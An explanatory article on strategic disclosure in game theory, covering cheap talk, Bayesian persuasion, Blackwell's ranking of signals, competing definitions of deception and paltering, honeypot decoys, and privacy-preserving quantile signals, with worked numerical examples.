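# Deception and privacy in strategic disclosure: how signals can hide private information from an adversary

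## What does it mean to inform someone strategically?

Strategic disclosure is the branch of game theory that studies what an informed party tells an uninformed one when the two want different things. For example, a government department knows its own needs better than the treasury that funds it, and the operator of a computer network knows which machines hold real data, which an intruder would like to find out. The informed party can speak, stay silent or blur the facts, and the other side knows that it makes this choice strategically. Most of the standard models come from economics and date from the early 1980s onward, but they build on older work in statistics and on research into repeated conflicts from the 1960s. Security engineers took up the subject later, because a defender often cannot avoid revealing something to an attacker.

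The *sender* knows a fact, the *private state*, that the *receiver* does not. The sender sends a signal, and the receiver sees it and acts. The receiver starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states, and revises it to a *posterior* after seeing the signal. To make this revision, the receiver needs to know or guess the *signaling rule*, the possibly random plan that determines which signal the sender sends in each state.

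Suppose an operator runs ten machines, two of which are decoys (engineers call them honeypots) meant to waste an intruder's time. Decoys answer slowly half the time, real machines a quarter of the time. An intruder who knows these figures probes a machine at random and gets a slow answer. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(decoy | slow) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3.

A slow answer raises the intruder's probability that the machine is a decoy from a prior of 0.2 to a posterior of one third. By the same calculation, a fast answer lowers it to 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh. Slowness suggests a decoy only because of the rule that sets how often each kind of machine answers slowly. If every machine always answered slowly, a slow answer would leave the probability at 0.2. Game theorists call this *pooling*, where different states produce the same signal. If decoys always answered slowly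 and real machines never did, the rule would be *separating*, and one probe would reveal whether a machine was a decoy.

### Who can bind whom

The models differ mainly in what constrains the sender's messages. In *cheap talk*, the sender can say anything in any state without penalty, and nobody can check it. Under *verifiable disclosure*, the sender holds evidence that it can withhold but cannot falsify. Under *commitment*, the sender announces a signaling rule before seeing the state and must then follow it. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies an intermediate case between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can lie but is penalized for it.

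The right to withhold evidence can fail to protect private information. Suppose a seller can prove the quality of its goods on a scale from 1 to 10, and the buyer pays more for better goods. A seller with a 10 will prove it. The buyer then infers that a silent seller has a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 will prove it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from proof. Economists call this unravelling, and the idea goes back to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. It requires the buyer to know that the seller has evidence. If some sellers have no proof, a seller with unfavourable evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

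These settings call for different notions of equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, which applies when nobody can commit, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other responds as well as it can, knowing that strategy. Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the same distinction to classify models of deception. They point out that a game may have several Nash equilibria, favorable to different players, and that nobody can tell beforehand which one will occur. This uncertainty matters less to a leader who can commit, because it can always announce its strategy from the Nash equilibrium it likes best, and it may find a better one.

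### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In its textbook version, the state θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a, also a number. The receiver wants the action to match the state and loses (a − θ)². The sender wants it higher by a bias b, which both sides know, and loses (a − θ − b)². For example, a department with b = 0.1 always wants a budget 0.1 above what a fully informed treasury would grant.

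Complete honesty cannot last here, because if the treasury took every figure at face value, a department with a true need of 0.4 would report 0.5. Gaps between the possible states can make honesty sustainable. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives an example with four states a quarter apart and a bias of 3/16. A sender at the lowest state misses its ideal by 3/16 if it tells the truth but by only 1/16 if it claims the next state up, so it lies. With a bias below 1/8, even the smallest lie would overshoot the ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so the sender would tell the truth. On a continuous scale, the sender can always find a lie small enough to be worth telling.

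What remains possible is vagueness. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. (Their existence proof contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

With two intervals the cutoff is easy to find. Call it t. A receiver who hears "low" knows only that θ lies between 0 and t, and chooses the midpoint, t/2. A receiver who hears "high" chooses (1 + t)/2. A sender exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between these actions, or senders near it would change their message. Its ideal action, t + b, therefore has to lie halfway between them:

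t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b.

At b = 0.1, the split falls at 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", and both choices are 0.25 away from the 0.4 that a sender at 0.3 would like. The "low" message is much more precise because a sender with an upward bias is more believable when it reports a low figure.

The same indifference condition applies at every cutoff, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. At b = 0.1, three intervals would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1, so the maximum is two. In *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the general limit, which is equivalent to requiring 2N(N − 1)b < 1 for N intervals. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. At b = 0.25, the lower of two intervals shrinks to zero length, and at that bias or above the sender conveys no information.

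A *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, also exists at every bias. Neither side can improve on it alone, so ruling it out requires a further criterion. One test, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, is whether a sender in the lowest state would want to prove its state if it could. At b = 0.1, babbling leads the receiver to choose 0.5. A sender at state 0 wants 0.1, so it would rather prove its state and get 0, and babbling fails the test. With two intervals, the same sender gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so it has no reason to prove its state and the two-interval equilibrium passes.

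Both sides would expect to do better with more honesty. The receiver's expected squared error is 1/12, about 0.083, under babbling and about 0.031 with the two intervals. The sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus b², so it is 0.041 with the two intervals but would be only 0.01 if the sender told the full truth in every state. Before it learns the state, the sender would therefore gladly commit to telling the truth, but once it knows the state, it prefers to exaggerate.

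The threshold of one quarter applies to a single message sent over a noiseless channel. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, reviews results for more complex arrangements. Krishna and Morgan found that a longer conversation, in which both parties' random messages jointly determine whether the sender will say more, can reveal some information for biases up to about 0.35. A trustworthy mediator who passes on altered messages raises the limit to one half. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, let a message go astray with some probability and found that a small enough amount of noise makes both sides better off at almost every bias. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states, so its arrival tells the receiver the state. If it doesn't arrive, the receiver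 can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and that doubt makes the sender willing to use it.

When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every cheap-talk equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs they would get from babbling, as Schelling recognized in 1960. Talk also fails when a sender wants the same yes-or-no answer whatever the facts, because it would always send whichever message produced that answer. But this second failure depends on there being only one thing to talk about. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky presents, a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale, and the buyer will take at most one. The buyer learns nothing from being told that one good is excellent, but can believe a claim that one is better than the other, because the seller does not care which good it sells. That comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to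 2/3.

### A rule announced in advance

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the sender the power to commit. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt, facing a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and who weighs the two errors equally. Both start from a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge therefore convicts when the posterior reaches 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that ties go the prosecutor's way.)

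If the prosecutor could simply assert guilt, the judge would learn nothing and always acquit. After a thorough investigation, reported honestly, the judge would convict only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing in advance what sort of investigation to run, with a legal duty to report its result. The best choice for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition, since the prosecutor announces the rule and reports every result truthfully.

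The prosecutor releases exactly enough information to change the verdict and withholds the rest, so the judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone without an investigation would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge rightly acquits 40 defendants and rightly convicts 30, which is again 70.

Forges goes through an example by Salamanca that shows how much commitment matters, in which the same two parties face the same decision under different arrangements. The sender's ranking of the receiver's four possible actions does not depend on the state. The sender's expected payoff is 0 with no communication, 2 with cheap talk, 2.5 with a mediator, and 2.8 when it commits to an announced rule. The receiver ends up with the same posteriors, equally often, in the cheap-talk equilibrium and under the announced rule. The sender's payoffs differ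 because a sender without commitment must be indifferent between its messages, or it would only ever send the better one. The receiver must therefore sometimes answer the better message with an action the sender dislikes. This is unnecessary when the sender is committed, because it then does not have to be indifferent. The receiver does better with the mediator (4.1) than under the announced rule (3.8).

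Commitment is a strong assumption, and Wolitzky remarks that it is often inappropriate. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with several examples. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favors the accused, a school can adopt a coarse grading policy and apply it to everyone, and major medical journals will consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling patients. Even when nothing binds the sender to its rule, the model gives an upper limit on the sender's gain, because no other form of communication would benefit the sender more than commitment.

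### Why beliefs cannot drift on average

The prosecutor moved the judge's verdicts a long way, but not the judge's average belief. In 60 cases of 100 the posterior is 0.5, in the other 40 it is 0, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The intruder's beliefs about the decoys behave in the same way: 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.2. This holds for every signaling rule, and the proof takes one line. Weight each posterior by the probability of the signal that leads to it, and add up:

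Σ Pr(signal) × Pr(state | signal) = Σ Pr(state and signal) = Pr(state).

So no rule can shift a Bayesian receiver's beliefs in one direction on average. If a signal makes guilt look more likely, its absence must make guilt look less likely. The same constraint explains why the prosecutor could not win convictions in more than 60 percent of cases. Each conviction requires a posterior probability of guilt of at least 0.5, and the average posterior across all cases must be 0.3, so convictions can make up at most 0.3/0.5 of all cases.

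The expected posterior is an average over all states, weighted by the prior. Among innocent defendants, the judge's mean posterior of guilt falls from 0.3 to 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21, while among guilty defendants it rises to 0.5. An informative rule moves the average belief toward the truth within each state, and these movements cancel in the weighted average. This also requires the receiver to know the actual rule. A naive judge who took each "guilty" label as proof would hold an average belief of 0.6, twice the prior.

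The converse also holds, and most of the theory relies on it. A sender who can commit can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion* (Tomala, 2021) gives the recipe. In each state, the sender sends a signal with probability equal to the posterior that the signal should produce on that state, times its overall probability, divided by the prior on that state. For an innocent defendant and the label "guilty", this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which gives the 3/7.

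A sender can therefore choose posteriors directly. Its payoff can be graphed against the receiver's belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. The sender can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the graph by mixing the two corresponding posteriors, so its highest expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve on or above the graph. For the prosecutor, that curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The sender does best to reveal nothing if the graph is concave, because mixing gains nothing, and to disclose everything if it is convex.

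### When one signal carries more than another

The prosecutor's investigation degrades the thorough one by changing each "innocent" result to "guilty" with probability 3/7. Adding noise to a signal without looking at the state again is called *garbling*. The statistician David Blackwell based a general ranking of signals on it, first in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and then, without the restriction to finitely many outcomes, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Blackwell's result, as stated in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026), is that one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, adds a third equivalent condition, that the better signal spreads the posteriors more widely around the prior.

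A defender who adds noise to a signal does not need to know what the attacker wants, because no attacker can decide better with the noisy version alone than with the original. Under this ranking, some decision makers can still do equally well with either version. The judge, for example, scored 70 out of 100 both with the prosecutor's investigation and without one.

Many pairs of signals have no ranking, and *Weighted Garbling* (2024) introduces a looser ordering to address this gap. For example, compare the prosecutor's investigation with a second test that never accuses the innocent but catches only half the guilty. The prosecutor's investigation can make the judge certain of innocence but never more than half sure of guilt. The second test can make the judge certain of guilt, but a clean result still leaves a probability of guilt of about 0.18. Garbling a signal only averages its posteriors,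 so it cannot create certainty that the original signal lacked. Neither test is therefore a garbling of the other. Which one reveals less depends on the observer, since a judge who convicts only when nearly certain of guilt needs the second test, while one who releases only when nearly certain of innocence needs the prosecutor's.

Blackwell's comparison also holds the sender's behavior fixed. Myerson's pigeon is a garbled channel because it does not always arrive. The receiver would learn more from a reliable pigeon if the sender used it in the same way, but the sender would use a reliable pigeon differently.

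## When does an honest-looking signal deceive?

Whether the prosecutor in the courtroom example deceives the judge depends on how we define deception. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) distinguishes between lying, deception and damage, which people conflate in everyday speech.

Whether a message is a lie depends only on what it says and the facts, not on the speaker's intentions or the listener's reaction. Sobel assumes that some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is one of these". Such a message is true if the actual state is among those it names, and a lie otherwise. It is the whole truth if it names only the actual state.

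Deception concerns beliefs, so it requires a model of how the receiver interprets each message. Roughly, a message deceives if the sender had another one that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. More exactly, write μ(θ | m) for the probability that the receiver gives to state θ after message m. When θ is the true state, m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which the receiver still thinks θ possible, such that

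μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that rules θ out. The beliefs after m are those after n, diluted with something false. An equivalent test uses odds: compared with n, m does not improve the odds of the true state against any other state, and worsens them against at least one.

A message is damaging in a given state if another message would have led the receiver to take an action that was better for the receiver in that state.

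### Lies that fool nobody

Suppose every referee overstates by one grade, calling competent candidates "good", good ones "excellent" and excellent ones "outstanding". An employer who knows this custom can work out each candidate's true grade, so the letters don't deceive, even though they are lies by the accepted meaning of their words. Sobel notes that people sometimes call such claims puffery.

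Kartik's model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows how exaggeration can remain the custom even when lying is penalized. The sender wants the receiver to overestimate its type, a number between 0 and 1, and faces a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts the claim. A sender who told the truth would do worse, because the receiver would discount that too and underestimate the type.

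Because the scale has a maximum, senders near the top have little room to exaggerate and bunch together on the highest claims, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. Higher lying costs bring claims closer to the truth, while very low lying costs lead to extreme inflation and a lot of bunching.

The same inflated messages do deceive receivers who take every claim literally instead of discounting it, as some do in a related model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani.

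### True statements that mislead

Paltering is an old word for misleading people without saying anything literally false. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, introduce it with the example of a furniture maker who has a shop-bought desk in his office. When a friend admires the workmanship, he answers "thank you". In another of their examples, a PhD books a restaurant table as "Dr.", hoping that the staff will expect a wealthy physician.

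Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that a palter has the same intent and effect as a lie and can do as much harm. It is also harder to identify and easier to deny, so people who want to mislead have good reason to prefer it. They conjecture that palters do more harm in total than lies, though they admit that the harm would be difficult to tally.

Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, discusses an advertisement claiming that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20 percent more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The manufacturer had a study to cite, but the US Federal Trade Commission objected that half the children in it showed no improvement, and argued that the claim was misleading though not literally false.

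Silence can work in the same way, even on a buyer who reasons perfectly. Suppose half of all products are good and half are bad, and half the sellers of each kind can prove their product's quality. Those who can prove their product is good do so, and those who can prove it is bad keep quiet. Of 100 sellers, 75 are then silent: 25 with good products and no proof, 25 with bad products and no proof, and 25 with bad products who are withholding proof. So the buyer gives a silent seller's product a two-thirds chance of being bad.

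A seller who withholds proof deceives the buyer under Sobel's definition, because showing the proof would have made the buyer certain. Yet the buyer's belief still moves toward the truth, from one half to two thirds. Withholding the proof therefore counts as deception if we compare the buyer's belief with the certainty that proof would have produced, but not if we compare it with the prior.

Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline because a sender could then count as deceptive even when nothing it said affected the receiver's beliefs. The philosopher Don Fallis (2015) sets a different standard in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, arguing that a signal does not mislead a receiver merely by leaving her less well informed than she could have been.

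### When deception must do damage

Sobel's definition of deception does not involve payoffs, and a deceptive message can even help the receiver. Suppose a patient has illness A, and a laboratory can send the doctor one of two reports. After the first, the doctor assigns a probability of 0.4 to A and 0.6 to illness B. After the second, the doctor assigns 0.2 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.5 to a third illness, C. The second report is deceptive because, compared with the first, it leaves the odds of A against B unchanged and lowers the odds of A against C.

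Now let the right drug be worth 10, a wrong drug −12 and no drug 0. After the first report, the doctor prescribes the drug for B because its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, and this harms the patient. After the deceptive report, every drug has a negative expected value, so the doctor prescribes nothing and the patient avoids the harm.

Sobel proves two results that rule out such cases when the sender affects the receiver only through messages. The first assumes that each state has its own correct action and that every other action is worth nothing to the receiver. Under that assumption, leaving aside ties between actions, any deceptive message has an alternative that would have served the receiver at least as well. The doctor example doesn't meet this condition, because prescribing nothing is never the best action for a known illness but is safer than prescribing the wrong drug.

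The second result restricts the message instead. Sobel calls m *strongly deceptive* if the beliefs after some other message n lie on the straight line between the beliefs after m and certainty of the truth. Replacing m with n then raises the probability of the true state without changing the relative odds of the false ones. If the receiver changes its action, the new action must be better in the true state, because only that state has become more likely. So strong deception harms the receiver whatever its preferences, as long as the two messages lead to different best actions.

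When there are only two states, such as a secret that is either yes or no, every deceptive message is strongly deceptive. Deception that changes the receiver's action therefore always harms the receiver in that instance. No message sent in equilibrium is damaging if the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing.

Sobel later extended the approach to a family of definitions, each suited to a kind of decision. For a buyer who only has to accept or reject an offer, for example, the definition is based on the total probability of the states in which accepting is right.

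Damage can also occur without a lie or deception. In the budget example with a bias of 0.1, a department that needs 0.31 truthfully reports "high", and the treasury grants 0.65. "Low" would have brought a grant of 0.15, which is nearer the mark. But "low" would not have informed the treasury better, since it rules out the true figure, so "high" is not deceptive. The same holds for every need between 0.3 and 0.4. The treasury can work all this out in advance and still does better by listening than by ignoring the department. (A definition that gave credit for near misses could classify the message differently, and Sobel suggests developing such definitions.)

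### The prosecutor's label

Security engineers use the word "deception" more broadly. For Sayin and Başar, a signal is deceptive if the sender strategically shapes its private information, by removing, changing or adding content, to control what the receiver perceives, even if the receiver's beliefs become no less accurate. They distinguish this from lying, which is presenting completely different information as if it were real. A lie works while the receiver trusts the sender. Once the receiver suspects lies, it may ignore the signal altogether, and the sender can no longer use the signal to influence it.

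In *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) use another broad definition of deception, from the philosopher James Mahon, which includes intentionally preventing someone from acquiring a true belief. Their taxonomy builds on a distinction from military studies between "hiding the real" and "showing the false", and both count as deception.

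When the prosecutor's investigation labels an innocent defendant "guilty", the label is deceptive under Sayin and Başar's definition. So are the correct labels, because the prosecutor designed the whole investigation to control the judge's perception. Whether the "guilty" label is a lie depends on its accepted meaning. It is false if "guilty" means that the defendant committed the crime, but true if it means only that the announced test came out positive.

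A sender who commits to a rule can still lie in the literal sense. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) study such a sender when the receiver sometimes detects lies, and find that the sender lies more as detection improves. When detection is unlikely enough, the additional lies completely offset the improvement, and neither side's payoff changes.

By Sobel's definition, a "guilty" label on an innocent defendant is deceptive, because it leaves the judge with a probability of innocence of 0.5, whereas the label "innocent" would have made it 1. It is also damaging, because the judge convicts someone whom the other label would have freed. The label is still deceptive if the prior is the baseline, since the judge began with a probability of innocence of 0.7. The same label on a guilty defendant is not deceptive, so half of the 60 "guilty" labels are deceptive.

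This application stretches the definition slightly, because Sobel's sender chooses a message after learning the state, while the prosecutor chooses only the investigation. The comparison is therefore between the label the investigation returned and the other label it might have returned.

### Can a signal deceive someone who knows the rule?

Some game theorists would deny that anyone can deceive a receiver like the judge, who knows exactly how often the investigation mislabels the innocent. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, regard false beliefs as incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis. They use "false" to mean inconsistent with the prior and the sender's actual strategy, and the judge's beliefs are consistent with both.

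*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) starts from the fact that, in equilibrium, enemies ignore each other's messages when sending them doesn't itself affect payoffs. Because deception succeeds in war, Crawford turns to models of people who reason imperfectly. One such person is the general in the novel *Three Kingdoms* who sees campfires on a road, takes them for a bluff and walks into the ambush.

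Signals that cost something to send are different. A poker player can know how often an opponent bluffs and still fold the better hand.

Philosophers and biologists have used fireflies to argue over when a signal is deceptive. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* works through an example with invented species. A male entering a new area expects a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2.

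At first only mates flash, so a male who sees a flash is certain that it comes from a mate. The first predator to imitate the signal therefore lowers his probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0. Once all predators imitate the signal and males have adapted, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. Even a predator's flash then makes the male's belief more accurate, because it raises his probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3.

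Fallis and Lewis (*Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, 2019) accept that imitation in such an equilibrium is sneaky but no longer deceptive. They compare it to a game with a ball under one of three cups. Turning over an empty cup raises the probability of each of the other two from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is also empty, so the player now gives a false possibility more probability, but nobody would say the player had been misled. On this view, a signal is deceptive only if it makes beliefs less accurate, and merely failing to improve them as much as possible is keeping someone in the dark.

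The philosopher Brian Skyrms counted a signal as misleading if it raised the probability of any false state. One objection to his approach, which Martínez makes in *Deception as Cooperation*, is that it can classify perfectly cooperative signaling as deceptive.

Under Sobel's definition, whether a predatory firefly deceives males by imitating a mate depends on what other signals it could send. If it also has a flash of its own that males would recognize, the imitation is deceptive. If it can only imitate or stay dark, and every predator imitates, the imitation is not deceptive, because darkness would suggest an empty area and no available signal would inform the male better.

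Adapting to a known rule does not always remove the deception. In a comment on the essay, one reader imagines a population in which 49 percent of people are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. If you ask a stranger "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes, the probability that the stranger is an evil liar rises from 2 percent to 3.9 percent. If the stranger is one, your belief in the exact truth has improved. But the probability that the stranger is evil has fallen from 51 percent to 3.9 percent, and you need that probability to decide whether to be friends. When the states are grouped as good and evil, the liar's answer deceives you even if you know the proportions.

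Another commenter describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to lie in any of four directions. Two thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest want to send the searcher the wrong way. The object is to the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, and so walks away from the object, even though the probability they give to north has risen from 1/4 to 1/3.

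Whether the searcher's beliefs have become more accurate depends on the measure. They have improved if we consider only the probability of the truth, but the sum of squared errors over all four directions has risen from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that specialists have not settled on a single measure. By Sobel's test, the lie is clearly deceptive, and strongly so, because "north" would have left the searcher with a probability of 2/3 for north. The lie is also damaging.

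Fallis and Lewis offer an equilibrium in which a signal misleads a fully informed receiver. Females of an imaginary species are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. Amphibious females claim to be terrestrial two-ninths of the time, and terrestrial females claim to be amphibious equally often. When a male hears "terrestrial" from an amphibious female, he lowers his probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9, even though he knows these frequencies. However, he would choose the same mating place after either claim, so she gains nothing by making the false one. The prosecutor's label is a stronger example because it changes the verdict.

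The disagreement is therefore partly about what makes a belief false. A receiver who knows the rule has probabilities that are correct over many cases, but a signal can still move them the wrong way in a particular case. Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds about mimicry. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they propose a new account of what signals mean, on which the imitation does mislead the receiver. According to the firefly essay, Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett take a signal's meaning from the situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. On their view, the flash means "mate here", which is false when a predator sends it, so in Sobel's terms the imitation is a lie even if it is not deceptive.

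### Hiding and deceiving

A signaling rule hides the private state completely if the receiver's beliefs stay at the prior whatever the state is. A signal deceives if it moves those beliefs further from the truth than the prior. For example, an operator who makes every machine in a network answer slowly hides which machines are decoys without deceiving anyone in this sense.

Under the original rule, decoys answer slowly more often than real machines do, so the rule does not hide the decoys. But when a real machine answers slowly, the intruder's belief moves further from the truth, because the probability they assign to the machine being real falls from 0.8 to about 0.67.

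Some definitions still count complete hiding as deception. Mahon's does if the operator intends to keep the intruder from learning the truth, and Sayin and Başar's does because the operator has strategically removed content. Sobel's does only if the sender could have sent a signal the receiver would have found more informative. For example, under Sobel's definition, a highly able worker deceives employers if she could prove her ability at some cost but chooses to blend in with everyone else.

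With two possible states, any signal that shifts beliefs without revealing the state must sometimes lower the probability of the true one, because the sender sends it in both states and it makes one of them seem less likely. The operator can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide whether to publish the full list of decoys or reveal nothing. The intruder then either learns the truth or learns nothing, so the intruder's beliefs never move away from the truth.

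Ordinary noise can also make beliefs less accurate. A real machine that answers slowly because its hardware is old misleads the intruder as much as one the operator slowed on purpose. Mahon excludes such accidents by requiring intention. Fallis and Lewis exclude them by requiring that the sender benefit in a way that explains why it sends the signal. Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, but the formal definition does not require it to be.

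## Can a receiver learn something useful and nothing about the private state?

An operator can hide the decoys by making every machine answer slowly, but then nobody can learn anything else from the response times. Senders often want to hide one fact while informing the receiver about another. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2026) gives the example of a government that wants to release the location of an enemy's weapons facility without exposing its source. The government could simply publish the location if it were independent of the source's identity, but the two are correlated because the source probably lives nearby.

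In this section, the *wanted fact* is what the receiver needs to know for a decision, and the *protected variable* is what the sender must hide. *Privacy-Preserving Signals* (Strack and Yang, 2024) defines a signal as privacy-preserving if the receiver's posterior about the protected variable equals its prior, whatever signal it sees. This means the signal and the protected variable are statistically independent, so the probability of each signal is the same for every value of the protected variable. The condition is stricter than the property all signaling rules share, which is that the posterior equals the prior on average. Even a receiver that knows the full signaling rule cannot use a privacy-preserving signal to improve its guess about the protected variable.

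This is a demanding standard, and Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, extend the theory to constraints that allow some leakage.

### Why leaving the attribute out fails

Suppose a recommender assesses job applicants from two equally common groups, A and B. The share of applicants who are qualified is 80 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. The employer wants to know whether an applicant is qualified, and the recommender must not reveal the applicant's group.

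When qualification is correlated with group, an honest report of whether an applicant is qualified reveals information about the applicant's group, even if the report leaves the group out. Of 1,000 applicants split equally between groups A and B, 400 are qualified members of A and 200 are qualified members of B. An employer who hears "qualified" therefore raises the probability that the applicant belongs to A from 1/2 to 2/3. An employer who hears "unqualified" lowers it to 1/4, because only 100 of the 400 unqualified applicants belong to A.

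Real data sets usually contain other clues to the private state. If a lender deletes race but keeps zip codes, the zip codes can stand in for race, as Strack and Yang (2023) note in *Privacy Preserving Signals*, an earlier draft of their paper. The hiring example has no such proxy, but the fact the receiver wants to learn itself reveals something about the private state, and the recommender cannot delete that fact without making the report useless.

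### Ranking people within their group

The recommender can instead rank the members of each group on a scale from 0 to 1, placing qualified people above unqualified ones and breaking ties at random. It then discloses only the rank. Of 1,000 applicants:

| Rank | Members of A | Members of B | Chance of being qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100, all unqualified | 100, all unqualified | 0 |
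| 0.2 to 0.6 | 200, all qualified | 200, all unqualified | 1/2 |
| Above 0.6 | 200, all qualified | 200, all qualified | 1 |

Each row contains equal numbers of A and B members, so the rank leaves the probability of each group at one half. Yet in 60 percent of cases, the employer learns for certain whether the applicant is qualified.

Suppose the employer gains 1 by hiring a qualified applicant and loses 1 by hiring an unqualified one. With no information, it would hire everyone and gain 0.2 per applicant on average. It would gain 0.4 with the rank and 0.6 with full information, so the rank provides half the benefit of full information.

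When a qualified member of A receives a middle rank, the employer's probability that the applicant is qualified falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so a signal that perfectly hides one fact can still mislead about another. The rank alone reveals nothing about group membership, but an employer who later learns that a middle-ranked applicant is qualified can infer that the applicant belongs to A.

The recommender can score each applicant without seeing the others, using a recipe from He et al. Let p be the share of qualified people in the applicant's group. If the applicant is qualified, the recommender draws a number at random between 1 − p and 1. If not, it draws one between 0 and 1 − p. The number has the same distribution as the rank.

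Three labels are enough, since the employer learns nothing more from the exact position within a row of the table. Qualified members of A get "yes" or "unclear" with equal probability, and unqualified members always get "no". Qualified members of B always get "yes", and unqualified members get "no" a third of the time and "unclear" otherwise. Each group then receives "yes" 40 percent of the time, "unclear" 40 percent and "no" 20 percent.

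### All private signals come from rankings

The ranking also works for a wanted fact with many possible values, such as a test score. The sender discloses each person's percentile within their own group, which Strack and Yang call the quantile signal. This signal is q = F(ω | θ), where ω is the wanted fact, θ is the protected variable and F is the share of group θ with a value of at most ω. If people share a value, the sender spreads them randomly over the percentiles they jointly occupy. Percentiles are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so q is independent of θ.

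The sender could also relabel the percentiles differently in each group, as long as the new labels are still spread evenly. For example, it could report A's percentiles in the usual order and B's in reverse. Strack and Yang call the result a *reordered quantile signal*. They prove that a signal preserves privacy if and only if it is a reordered quantile signal or a garbling of one, meaning a version with noise added.

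One direction of the proof is easy. A reordered quantile signal is private because every label occurs equally often in every group, and adding noise that does not depend on the state cannot add information about the group.

Conversely, every private signal is a garbling of a reordered ranking. Take any private signal, and suppose someone sees it and also knows the applicant's group. If that person is still unsure about the wanted fact, the sender can add detail to the signal, separately within each group, until no doubt remains. The refined signal stays private if the sender keeps each of its values as frequent in one group as in any other, which is always possible. The original signal is a garbling of this refined one. Now rescale the refined signal so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In each group, every value of the wanted fact takes up a share of the scale equal to its frequency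 in that group. The ranking has the same shares in a different order, so the refined signal is a reordered ranking.

By the same argument, nobody can improve on a reordered quantile signal without giving up privacy. The signal and the group together already determine the fact the receiver wants to learn, so further information could only reveal something about the group.

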